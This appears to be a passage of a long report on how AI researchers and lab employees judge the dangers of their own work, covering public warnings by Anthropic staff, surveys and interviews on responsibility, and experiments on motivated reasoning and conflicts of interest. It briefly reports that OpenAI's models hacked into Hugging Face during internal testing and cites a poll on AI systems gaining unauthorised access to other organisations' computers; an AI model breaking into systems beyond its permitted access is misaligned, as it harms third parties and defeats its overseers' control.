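Jacob Coxon was one of the named signatories from Anthropic. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

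"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, but he criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. TechSpot quoted him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This comparison comes from one person who had spent only a few months at one of the two companies.

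The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises Coxon's complaint: safety work is inadequate given the pressure it operates under, and private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that pressure to race would lead people to cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead.

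Coxon's most widely quoted claim was that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". This fits poorly with the remark that many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes, which would mean that only some of those building AI are earnestly afraid.

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said that he personally put the chance at more than 10%. Others who share that belief could put the chance at 1% or 50%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence.

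Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that they carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals are less responsible. He also wrote that current methods can "nudge" models towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them.

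Marks also wrote, without giving figures, that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Mowshowitz's impression that far more than 4% of the best-known employees signed the July letter would fit this claim, but the organisers seem to have focused on well-known people. Among published researchers more broadly, Grace's survey found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

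If Marks is right that senior staff at frontier companies are more concerned, it may be because they know more about unreleased models and how well the safeguards work. They may also have joined when these companies were small and mostly attracted people who already took the danger seriously, in which case their seniority explains little of their concern. Or they may feel freer to say what they think. Only the first explanation would make their greater concern a reason for outsiders to worry more.

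There is less testimony from Google DeepMind. According to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, Alex Turner, who left the company in June 2026 over similar concerns, wrote that many people in AI research think their work might kill everybody. This is also a claim about colleagues, and Turner worked on safety, where such worries are most common.

Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon. But departing staff had aimed most of their earlier public criticism at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

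### Are the warnings marketing?

Many readers saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, because a technology that could end the world sounds like a powerful one to own, and strict regulation might suit large companies that can afford to comply with it. Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt".

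His finances make his warning somewhat more credible. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned OpenAI shares, though. Their value might rise if investors took his warning as a sign of how powerful AI had become, but it might fall if the warning led to tighter regulation, and his post also attacked OpenAI.

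Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, told potential investors in the post that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. This is harder to explain as advertising, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and a marketing department would presumably have left that admission out.

Concern about AI risk also predates the companies' products. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false" because these concerns go back decades, according to openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. In Bensinger's small 2021 survey, risk specialists at OpenAI gave a median of 26%. Because ChatGPT did not yet exist and the survey published no names, it is hard to see what they could have been promoting.

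In 2023 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, said he had never worried about the technology, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was similarly relaxed. If fear were good for business, their companies should have used it too. Altman's record is more ambiguous. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when the company had a popular product, he sounded far more cheerful. He may have changed his mind, or he may have talked up the danger when it attracted funding and played it down when it might have put off customers.

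Employees also seem sincere in private conversations with reporters. Axios had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months before Coxon resigned, and found them "increasingly spooked". It seems more likely that they were really worried than that dozens of people pretended to be for months, though some of them could have been pretending.

Marketing is therefore a poor explanation of what these researchers believe, though it better explains some of what their employers do. A company can share its employees' fears and still endorse a letter because doing so makes it look responsible and requires no immediate sacrifice. Evidence that the researchers are sincere also does not show that their estimates are right, since people can be sincerely mistaken about a technology they have spent their careers on.

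### The industry and the employer

These statements are much bleaker about AI in general than about the speaker's own employer or work.

| Speaker | AI in general | Employer | Own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon (resigned) | No other human activity is as dangerous | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic acts responsibly | Left the industry |
| Hubinger (Anthropic) | More than 10% chance that it kills everyone within a decade | Trying its best, but has no plan yet for superintelligence | No estimate |
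| Marks (Anthropic) | Could cause extinction within a few years | No separate judgement | Hopes it reduces the risk |

Hubinger criticises Anthropic's lack of a plan, but every developer shares that unsolved problem. His criticism leaves open whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Marks describes why "AI developers" continue, which includes Anthropic but does not single it out.

Similarly, only one of the 70 comments on the July letter directly describes the writer's own employer as making a catastrophe more likely. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that greatly increase the risk. Roughly 20 people blamed competition, and they all worked for one of the competitors, but everyone in that group except Scholz described the race as something that happens to companies or that companies in general take part in.

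There are innocent explanations for this. The letter was about the whole industry, so most people wrote about that. Someone who thinks their employer makes the world more dangerous is also more likely to leave, which would take them off the list. Safety researchers like Marks may also be right that their own work helps.

But criticising an employer by name is also riskier than warning about AI in general, especially where the law does little to protect staff who speak out. Coxon signed the industry-wide letter while he worked at Anthropic and published his criticism of the company on the day he resigned. If others hold back in the same way, current staff will appear more satisfied with their employers in their public statements than they are.

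## Do researchers place the danger in their own work or in its use by others?

According to the usual reading of the University College London survey, AI researchers worry more about what other people will do with AI than about how they and their colleagues build it. That reading is roughly right, although the gap is smaller than it first appears. The survey questions were about AI in general, and researchers can worry about that without thinking about their own projects. In a few smaller studies, people answered questions about the AI systems they were building, and many had given little thought to the harm their own work could do.

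### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single greatest worry about AI. Malicious use, which the team defines as intentional harm by members of the public or criminals, was the most common, appearing in 10.6% of the 3,718 answers. Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, came second at 9.9%. The team groups these two with overuse and uncritical use as "downstream use", or what happens once a system leaves the lab and reaches its users. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of the four.

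The team contrasts these answers with a smaller number of worries about the technology itself or its makers, and gives six examples.

| Worries about use | Share | Worries about the technology or its makers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Hype | 5.1% |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Poor performance | 4.0% |
| Overuse | 3.3% | Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | "Black box" systems | 3.8% |
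| | | Profit motive | 3.2% |
| | | Training data | 1.1% |
| Sum | 26.8% | Sum | 21.1% |

The two sums are only about six points apart, though both count some answers more than once because the team could put an answer in up to three categories. No single worry about developing AI came up nearly as often as malicious use, partly because the team divided the worries about development into narrower categories.

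Researchers probably worry more about use than about development, but the size of the gap also depends heavily on which concerns go in each column. Alignment and control (4.0%), the behaviour of technology companies (2.1%) and the speed of development (1.6%) could reasonably join the right-hand column, raising its total to 28.8%. Misinformation (8.8%) could join the left-hand column, raising its total to 35.6%.

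Neither column measures how many people worry about their own work. Most respondents were at universities, and a university researcher who names the profit motive or the concentration of power is presumably thinking of large companies, so the share who had their own research in mind is probably well below 21%.

### How the team sorted the answers

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussing these with colleagues, the team settled on 51 and sorted the remaining answers.

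Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement and notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case. Their answers often left it unclear who would misuse AI, or whether the harm would be deliberate. One answer in the misuse category, for example, warns that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. The paper doesn't report how often two people sorting the same answers would have agreed. The combined figure of nearly 25% is therefore more reliable than the split between malicious use and misuse, since an answer placed in the wrong one of the two still counts towards the total.

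Some answers could fit either category. The paper's example of malicious use is one respondent's worry about "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". The biggest AI developers are also corporations, so the respondent may have meant the makers of AI as well as its users.

Researchers who see the danger in use may still hold developers responsible. Two thirds of the survey's respondents thought that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do, which surprised O'Donovan's team. But researchers can agree with this more easily if they don't count themselves among the creators. The survey's wording was "the people who create AI systems", and a researcher who publishes a training method may take that to mean the company that later uses it.

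### Asking people about their own work

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. Nine worked mainly on AI, and the others in areas such as security and accessibility. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so regularly. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. Many said this was partly because they lacked knowledge and experience of the subject, and junior researchers felt especially unprepared. Yet 18 of the 20 said their own research had already had unintended effects.

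The interviewers began by explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science, so that nobody would feel accused. That probably made it easier to admit to doing little. The finding that nobody thinks ahead may be slightly too strong, because one doctoral student recalled that an adviser had turned down an idea over its possible harmful uses.

People in industry gave similar answers. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies developing AI for uses such as healthcare, factories and vehicles. All six thought that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but said that their AI development practices did not take ethics into account.

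For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people and also spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI, the name many companies give to their efforts to prevent unfairness, privacy violations and other harms.) A governance team there had written templates and training materials and coached the data scientists to use them. Most of the data scientists did as little as they could. One skipped the sections of a form on fairness and validation. Another, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

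These three studies are small, and the people in them don't represent AI researchers as a whole. None focused on frontier AI companies. A much larger body of evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2020, its organisers required every paper to include a statement about its possible good and bad effects on society.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. In about 10% of them, researchers effectively declined to answer, for example by writing "Not applicable". The figure ranges from 7% to 11% depending on how one counts ambiguous cases. The rate was 11% for papers written entirely by academics and 7% for those written entirely by company staff, but this difference could be due to chance.

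The median statement across all papers was 138 words long, though the one in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 ran to 4,337. On average, authors used 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This suggests they wrote more about benefits than harms, but the measure is crude because both words also have technical meanings in machine learning.

The statements show what researchers were willing to publish, which may differ from what they believed. The organisers had warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds, so authors had a reason to play down the harms. Many also seem to have treated the statement as a chore. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers who mostly saw it as a burden and spent less than two hours on it. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the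 requirement with a checklist that includes a question on whether authors have discussed possible negative effects.

People in these studies rarely said that their work was dangerous. To explain why they didn't worry more, they mostly made one of four claims: that their part is harmless, that harm depends on the user, that another team handles it, or that it is too early to say. A psychologist might see some of these as moral disengagement, the habits of thought that let people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do. But a convenient claim can still be true, and each of these could be checked against evidence.

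### "My part is harmless"

Several of the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed thought their work was safe because they meant well. One said that her research was designed to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". This argument is weak because good intentions make someone less likely to build a harmful tool on purpose, but don't rule out unintended consequences.

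Another participant, who worked on language software, had a better argument. This researcher said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". This claim about marginal risk can be checked. It would be false if people who spread fake news used the model, or methods derived from it, and this made their campaigns cheaper or more convincing than the alternatives would have.

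Most research projects, taken one at a time, are probably harmless, because few of them have much effect of any kind. But they can't all be harmless if AI as a whole does serious harm, unless the harm works as it did in the asbestos mines, where no single exposure made the difference. A researcher therefore needs some reason to think her own project is one of the harmless ones.

The data scientists at the technology organisation didn't seem to have looked for such a reason. Nahar and colleagues suspected news coverage was partly to blame. Because stories about unfair AI tend to be about race and gender, someone whose project involves neither may conclude that it has no problems, and overlook privacy or safety.

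The team ran an experiment to test whether people would find more harms if they looked harder. Most of the 29 practitioners who took part had no special interest in responsible AI. Each described a system of their own and then listed harms it might cause. Some could read ordinary stories about possible harms, while others could read stories that a language model had written to be vivid, surprising and severe. In one story of the second kind, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

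Practitioners who saw vivid stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm. One said, "I didn't know this can happen". If a few stories can change the list of harms that much, the original judgement that a project raised no concerns probably involved little thought.

But a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. The story-writing system picked the most severe examples it had produced, regardless of how likely they were, so some practitioners may have worried about harms that will never happen. To find out, someone would have to follow the systems for a few years and see which harms occurred. The experiment also measured only immediate reactions, so the practitioners may soon have gone back to ignoring the forms.

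### "Harm depends on the user"

Some NeurIPS authors wrote in their statements that the effects of their method were hard to discuss because they would depend on its application. Five of the six developers in Vakkuri's study worried that their systems might cause harm, and most had taken precautions, such as designing a system so that even its wrong decisions would do little damage. Vakkuri and colleagues found that, beyond these precautions, the developers left the main responsibility to the user. A doctor, for example, would have to make an informed decision about whether to follow the software's advice. The paper supports many of its findings with quotations but gives none for this one, so this finding rests more heavily on the researchers' interpretation.

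The same developers thought users had little need to know how the systems worked. One, who built software for paper mills, didn't think the workers needed to know what happened inside it. Another worried that users might expect the information to be perfect, but didn't know how much of a problem this was and said, "I haven't really spoken to our end-users".

People can use a machine safely without understanding it, as most drivers do. But if developers rely on users to catch a system's mistakes, they should test whether users can do so. They could plant errors in the system's advice during a trial and count how many the doctors or mill workers notice. If users catch nearly all the errors, it is reasonable to leave the final check to them.

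With deliberate misuse, the user clearly matters, but so does the system:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

If one user in 1,000 tries to write a computer virus with an AI model, and one attempt in ten succeeds, then one user in 10,000 causes harm. The police could cut that by 90% by deterring nine in ten would-be attackers, and the developer could cut it by the same amount with a safeguard that stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The harm depends on the two rates multiplied together, so it makes little sense to ask which one it "really" depends on.

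The harm from most misuse does depend on the user, but that supports leaving the problem to others only if nothing the developer does would change the result. This would be the case if attackers who met a safeguard could switch to another tool that worked just as well. A company can test this by asking the same people to attempt the same harmful task with its model, with a version that has stronger safeguards, and with other freely available tools. If they do equally well with all three, the developer's choices make little difference to that task.

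Researchers who worry mostly about misuse may also be right that it is the larger danger. One of the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, is that people will deliberately use AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop weapons or cause mass harm. The experts put the chance that this will lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% if nobody takes further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. More experts (27%) included this risk among their top three concerns than any other.

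Another category, dangerous capabilities, received almost the same probability (21.5%). It covers harm from what AI systems can do, whether through misuse, accident or systems acting against their makers' wishes. Because the two categories overlap, the study can't show how much of the total danger comes from misuse. It does suggest that misuse is a reasonable concern, but that much of the danger has other causes.

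Some harms involve no malicious user. Nobody in the lift story meant harm. When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing them itself, so no customer was involved.

### "Another team handles it"

Several university researchers in Do's study relied on their institutional review boards, which approve studies involving human participants, to consider wider harms too. One thought that the board "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of a project. But Do's team points out that the US rules for these boards exclude a project's effects on society. Many AI projects also have no human participants, so a board may never see them.

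Others relied on colleagues, and doctoral students and more senior researchers could easily leave the job of considering possible harms to each other. The students expected their advisers to have thought of the harms already, while some of the more senior researchers believed ethics courses had prepared the students to deal with such problems themselves.

At the organisation that Nahar's team observed, a data scientist could also reasonably say that somebody else was responsible for preventing harm, because there was a governance team. But the governance team depended on the data scientists to describe their systems and identify the risks, which they mostly failed to do. One project team filled in its forms only after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied.

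Regulators or specialists do sometimes handle a system's risks. A medical software developer in Vakkuri's study said the company thought less about ethics because it already had strict regulations to follow. If the regulations are good, that may be a sensible use of time. Specialists may well judge some risks better than the people who built the system, who are often experts in something else.

To find out whether another team is handling the problem, a researcher could ask who is supposed to check for the harm, what information they receive, whether they can stop the project, and whether they have ever stopped or changed one. A record of changes is good evidence that the checks work. A lack of changes is harder to interpret because every project may have been safe, but it is suspicious if the team has reviewed hundreds. The rules for review boards are enough to show that these boards don't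 handle harm to society.

### "It is too early to say"

Researchers often publish a method long before anyone turns it into a product. One participant in Do's study said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system at work in the real world. In a NeurIPS paper quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, researchers wrote that applying their work to real data might raise ethical questions, but called this "an indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect".

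Researchers who place the danger in how others use their work may be right when that work is basic research. A faster way to train neural networks could help hospitals to detect cancer and governments to spy on their citizens, and its inventors may be no better than anyone else at predicting which use will matter more. Ashurst and colleagues found that researchers opted out of the impact statement for 25% of theoretical papers but only 2% of papers on applications. This may be because the effects of theory are harder to predict. However, the organisers had told researchers that they could opt out if their work was very theoretical, so some were simply using that option.

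Researchers can sometimes predict the general direction of an effect without knowing the details. The inventor of the faster training method can't list all its uses, but can be fairly confident that it will make powerful models cheaper and available sooner. For someone worried about the pace of AI development, that may be the most important effect.

A problem that nobody tried to foresee can also easily look like one that nobody could have foreseen. One team in Do's study released a demonstration of its system. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researchers spent nights fixing it. The team "never thought" there would be so much interest. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that, but a colleague who had released a popular demonstration before might have warned them.

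A forecasting study could test whether researchers are unable to foresee harmful uses of their work or just don't look for them. Before a few hundred papers were published, their authors would estimate the chance of various harmful uses within five years, and so would independent researchers who had read the papers. If neither group did better than guesswork, the effects were unforeseeable. If the independent researchers did well on papers whose authors had written that nothing could be said about the effects, those authors probably hadn't looked for them. The 2020 impact statements offer a quicker but weaker test, because anyone who reads them today already knows a good deal about what happened next.

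Many participants in Do's study thought that possible misuse of their work didn't need attention yet, but none could explain at what stage it would. People who say it is too early should be able to say when it will be time. Waiting can also make problems harder to fix. Two participants discovered the unintended consequences of their work only after publishing it, when they could no longer easily change the paper.

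### Whom outsiders hold responsible

The experts in the Delphi study also rated how responsible seven groups were for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). For nearly all 24 risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5. The experts rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly for most risks. They rated AI users and the wider public affected by AI as no more than moderately responsible, although they considered these groups the most vulnerable.

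These experts therefore agree with many of the UCL respondents that misuse is a major danger, but they expect developers to do much of the work of preventing it. In their comments, they explain that a developer can add a safeguard once and protect against misuse by millions of users, whereas the public can do little about an attack that somebody else is planning. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, writing that individuals are responsible for spreading misinformation but the platforms "are the best point of intervention".

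The ratings are less clear as a judgement of who is to blame, because the study defined responsibility as a mixture of three things: how far a group ought to act, how able it is to act and how much it contributes to the harm. The experts gave one rating to cover all three. Governments could score 5 for a cyberattack because they have the power to prevent it, even if they did nothing to cause it, and a developer could score 5 for any of the three reasons.

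The seven groups also leave out university researchers and individual employees, so the study can't show how much responsibility the people in Do's interviews bear. The British public seems to hold individuals much less responsible than companies, at least for one kind of incident. YouGov asked who was most responsible when AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, and 8% the government or regulators. The question was about accidents during testing, so the answers don't show whom people would blame if a criminal misused a finished product.

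The Delphi experts may have had their own reasons for placing responsibility on others. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 9 worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, so only about one in eleven clearly belonged to the groups the panel held most responsible. The rest may be right about where responsibility lies, but most of them were assigning it to somebody else, like the developers who leave it to users.

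## How can a stake in the work distort an estimate of its risk?

A researcher with a stake in a project can underestimate its danger even while trying hard to be fair. Psychologists attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects how people look for and weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. The bias is hard to detect from the estimate alone, since a low estimate may be correct.

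### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two goals people can have when they reason. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. An engineer who is about to fly in a plane she designed wants to know whether the wing will hold. If her bonus depends on the wing passing inspection, she also wants the answer to be yes. Most people who assess their own work probably have both goals at once.

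Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. They feel objective because they have real reasons for their view. They don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, and that if they had wanted a different conclusion, they might have recalled the rest and reached the opposite view.

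In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only if the article described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. This helps to answer an old objection, that heavy coffee drinkers may doubt such an article simply because they already thought coffee was safe, and not because they have a stake in the answer. Men who drink a lot of coffee presumably thought so too, but the risk in the article didn't apply to them.

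Wanting to believe something can affect which evidence people look for, and they do much of this looking in memory. In another experiment in Kunda's review, people who had just been told that brushing their teeth was bad for them recalled doing it less often than people who had been told it was good for them. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants to think her team is careful may remember the release it delayed more easily than the tests it cut short.

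Wanting a particular conclusion can also affect how hard people test the evidence they find. Kunda and a colleague, B. R. Sherman, gave people a detailed account of a study on caffeine and disease. Readers with a reason to disbelieve the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound. They could still tell the better parts of the study from the worse ones, so they were reading carefully despite their bias. Expertise may therefore give limited protection, because someone who knows a lot about testing AI models can find more faults in a test with alarming results.

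People can also stop looking for errors once they get a result that suits them. A team that gets an alarming test result may rerun the test, check the code and question the grading, but do none of this after a reassuring result. Each check is good practice, but a team that checks only alarming results will miss errors in the reassuring ones and so tend to underestimate the risk.

People need a plausible case for the conclusion they want, so motivated reasoning is easiest where the facts are vague. Kunda cites research in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones, and this tendency weakened when they had to use a specific definition. The risk that a researcher's work adds is very ambiguous, because it depends on what would have happened without her. A stake in the work should therefore distort her view of her own contribution to the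 risk more than her view of whether a model passed a particular test.

### Ten signals

Small biases in weighing evidence can add up. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. She then sees ten independent signals, five alarming and five reassuring. Each alarming signal is twice as likely to appear if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, and each reassuring signal is twice as likely to appear if the model is safe. All ten are equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of 2. A fair reader starts with odds of 1 to 1, doubles them for each alarming signal and halves them for each reassuring one:

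fair odds = 1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1, which is a probability of 50%

Now suppose the researcher gives each alarming signal half its proper weight in log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add together. An alarming signal then multiplies her odds by √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2:

biased odds = 1 × (√2)⁵ × (½)⁵ ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%

She will probably feel she has been fair, because she has counted every alarming signal as evidence of danger. More of the same mixed evidence makes her error worse. After ten signals of each type, the fair reader's estimate is still 50%, but hers is 3%.

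Strong evidence still persuades the biased reader, as we would expect if motivated reasoning has to stay plausible. If eight of the ten signals are alarming, the fair reader's estimate reaches 98% and the biased reader's reaches 80%.

A researcher can also misjudge the risk while giving every signal its proper weight. Suppose she reads the original ten in random order and stops as soon as the reassuring ones outnumber the alarming ones. Five times out of six, she will stop early with an estimate of 33%. Otherwise, she will read all ten and stay at 50%. Her estimate can't fall below 33%, so stopping early does less damage in this example than underweighting the bad news.

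An outsider can't tell how a researcher arrived at a risk estimate of 15%, because someone judging the evidence fairly would give a similar estimate after seeing two or three more reassuring signals than alarming ones. To learn whether stakes distort judgement, and by how much, psychologists have to give people a stake and see what changes.

### Plaintiffs, defendants and auditors

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran an experiment with a mock lawsuit based on a real case. They paired up 98 business students and randomly assigned one member of each pair to play the plaintiff, a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other to play the defendant, the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages about the case. Before negotiating, they guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward if they came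 close.

Participants who played the plaintiff guessed that the judge's award was, on average, $21,783 higher than those who played the defendant did. That gap is more than two thirds of the actual award of $30,560. Because roles were assigned at random, a selection effect can't explain it.

Some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between them was only $4,676, which could be due to chance, and 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. The instructions also mentioned that judges' decisions tend to disappoint both sides, so some students may have responded to that warning instead. But in separate work, the researchers found that telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves. Reading about motivated reasoning may therefore not protect an AI researcher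 from it.

When people learn of their stake also seems to matter. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which some students learned which side they were on before reading the case, and others after reading it and making their guesses. Students who learned their side first settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from this line of work that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If the same is true of AI researchers, someone who studies a company's safety record before applying for a job there should judge it more fairly than someone who studies it after joining.

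The original study probably overestimated the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the earlier version of the experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis that knowing one's side in advance has no effect on settlement. They still count the replication as a success, which seems too favourable a description of these results.

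Professionals may be biased too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which a company had pushed the limits of acceptable accounting. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when working for the company and 21% of the time when working for the investor.

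A gap that large would arise by chance only about 4 times in 100, but a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the company's items, showed no significant difference. So the evidence is fairly weak. On the other hand, nobody's income depended on the answers, and an auditor who could lose a real client would face much more pressure. The consent form also had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which must have made people wary.

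Moore and colleagues also asked members of the public to act as agents for someone buying or selling a company. The agents gave a public valuation and then a private one, which earned them a bonus if it was close to a neutral expert panel's valuation. Their private valuations were biased as well, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public. If AI company staff are similar, an anonymous survey will let them answer without fear of their bosses, but their answers will still be biased.

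None of these participants built AI systems, so applying the results to people who do takes some guesswork. The experiment in which Nahar and colleagues showed practitioners vivid stories is more relevant, but it doesn't show that having a stake in the work causes people to overlook harms.

### What AI researchers stand to lose

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages. A researcher who resigns one year into a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $3 million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, but others in his position may have found it easier to conclude that they should stay a little longer.

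Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 changed its employees' financial stake in the company. When a company is private, employees often can't sell their shares easily, so their wealth depends on its success whatever they think of the company. After a public listing, and once any restrictions on selling end, employees who have doubts can sell. Those who keep their shares can see every day how news about the company affects their savings.

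Researchers also have social stakes. Their closest friends may be colleagues, and it is hard to judge a project reckless without thinking less of the people who work on it. Their standing in the field may rest on a technique that they would have to call dangerous. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

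Someone who joined a company to make AI safe has a further stake, since if she judged the work harmful, she would have to admit that her years of effort had made things worse. But people who believe in a mission have a reason to find out whether they are achieving it. The experiments in Kunda's review suggest that caring about an issue makes people think about it more thoroughly without necessarily making them less partisan.

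The danger to her own life gives a researcher good reason to judge the field-wide risk accurately, but much less reason to judge the risk from her own work accurately. In the example at the start of this report, each of a company's 1,000 researchers added 5 in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone. If one of them wrongly believes that she adds nothing and stays in her job, her mistake raises her own chance of dying by 5 in a million. If she correctly concludes that she adds to the risk and resigns, she is certain to lose her job and her unvested shares. Her mistake adds 40,000 expected deaths worldwide, but self-interest gives her almost no reason to avoid it.

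### Bringing beliefs into line with the job

People may also change their beliefs to fit what they are already doing. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash, such as "this technology could kill everyone" and "I am helping to build it". A researcher could relieve this discomfort by resigning or by deciding that the technology is fairly safe. She could also keep both her job and her high estimate of the field-wide risk by coming to believe that her own work reduces the danger. Many AI company staff do think the field is very dangerous and their own work less so, but they would also think this if their work really did reduce the danger.

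In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith persuaded people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. According to Kunda, these people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who had not praised it rated it about −0.45. Those who praised the task had come to like it more, but not nearly as much as they had claimed, so their experience of the task still limited what they could believe.

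Psychologists later concluded that dissonance arises only when people freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences. This would make it especially likely among people who choose to build a technology they consider dangerous. But in 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related experiment in 39 laboratories. People who wrote essays against their own views did shift towards what they had written, but having a free choice made no significant difference. That casts doubt on dissonance, the usual explanation for the shift.

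The psychologist Albert Bandura described eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. The AI examples in the table are invented, except for the two that name a study. Neither study tested for moral disengagement.

| Mechanism | What people do | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Treat harm as the price of a worthy goal | "We have to build it first to make it safe" |
| Euphemistic labelling | Use mild words for a harmful act | Calling a rushed release "learning from deployment" |
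| Advantageous comparison | Point to something worse | "Our rivals hardly test their models at all" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Hold whoever gave the order responsible | "Management approved the launch" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spread responsibility across a group | Doctoral students and their advisers each relied on the other to consider harms (Do and colleagues) |
| Disregarding consequences | Avoid or play down news of harm | A data scientist skipped a form's section on fairness (Nahar and colleagues) |
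| Dehumanisation | Treat those affected as less than fully human | Thinking of people who lose their jobs only as "headcount" |
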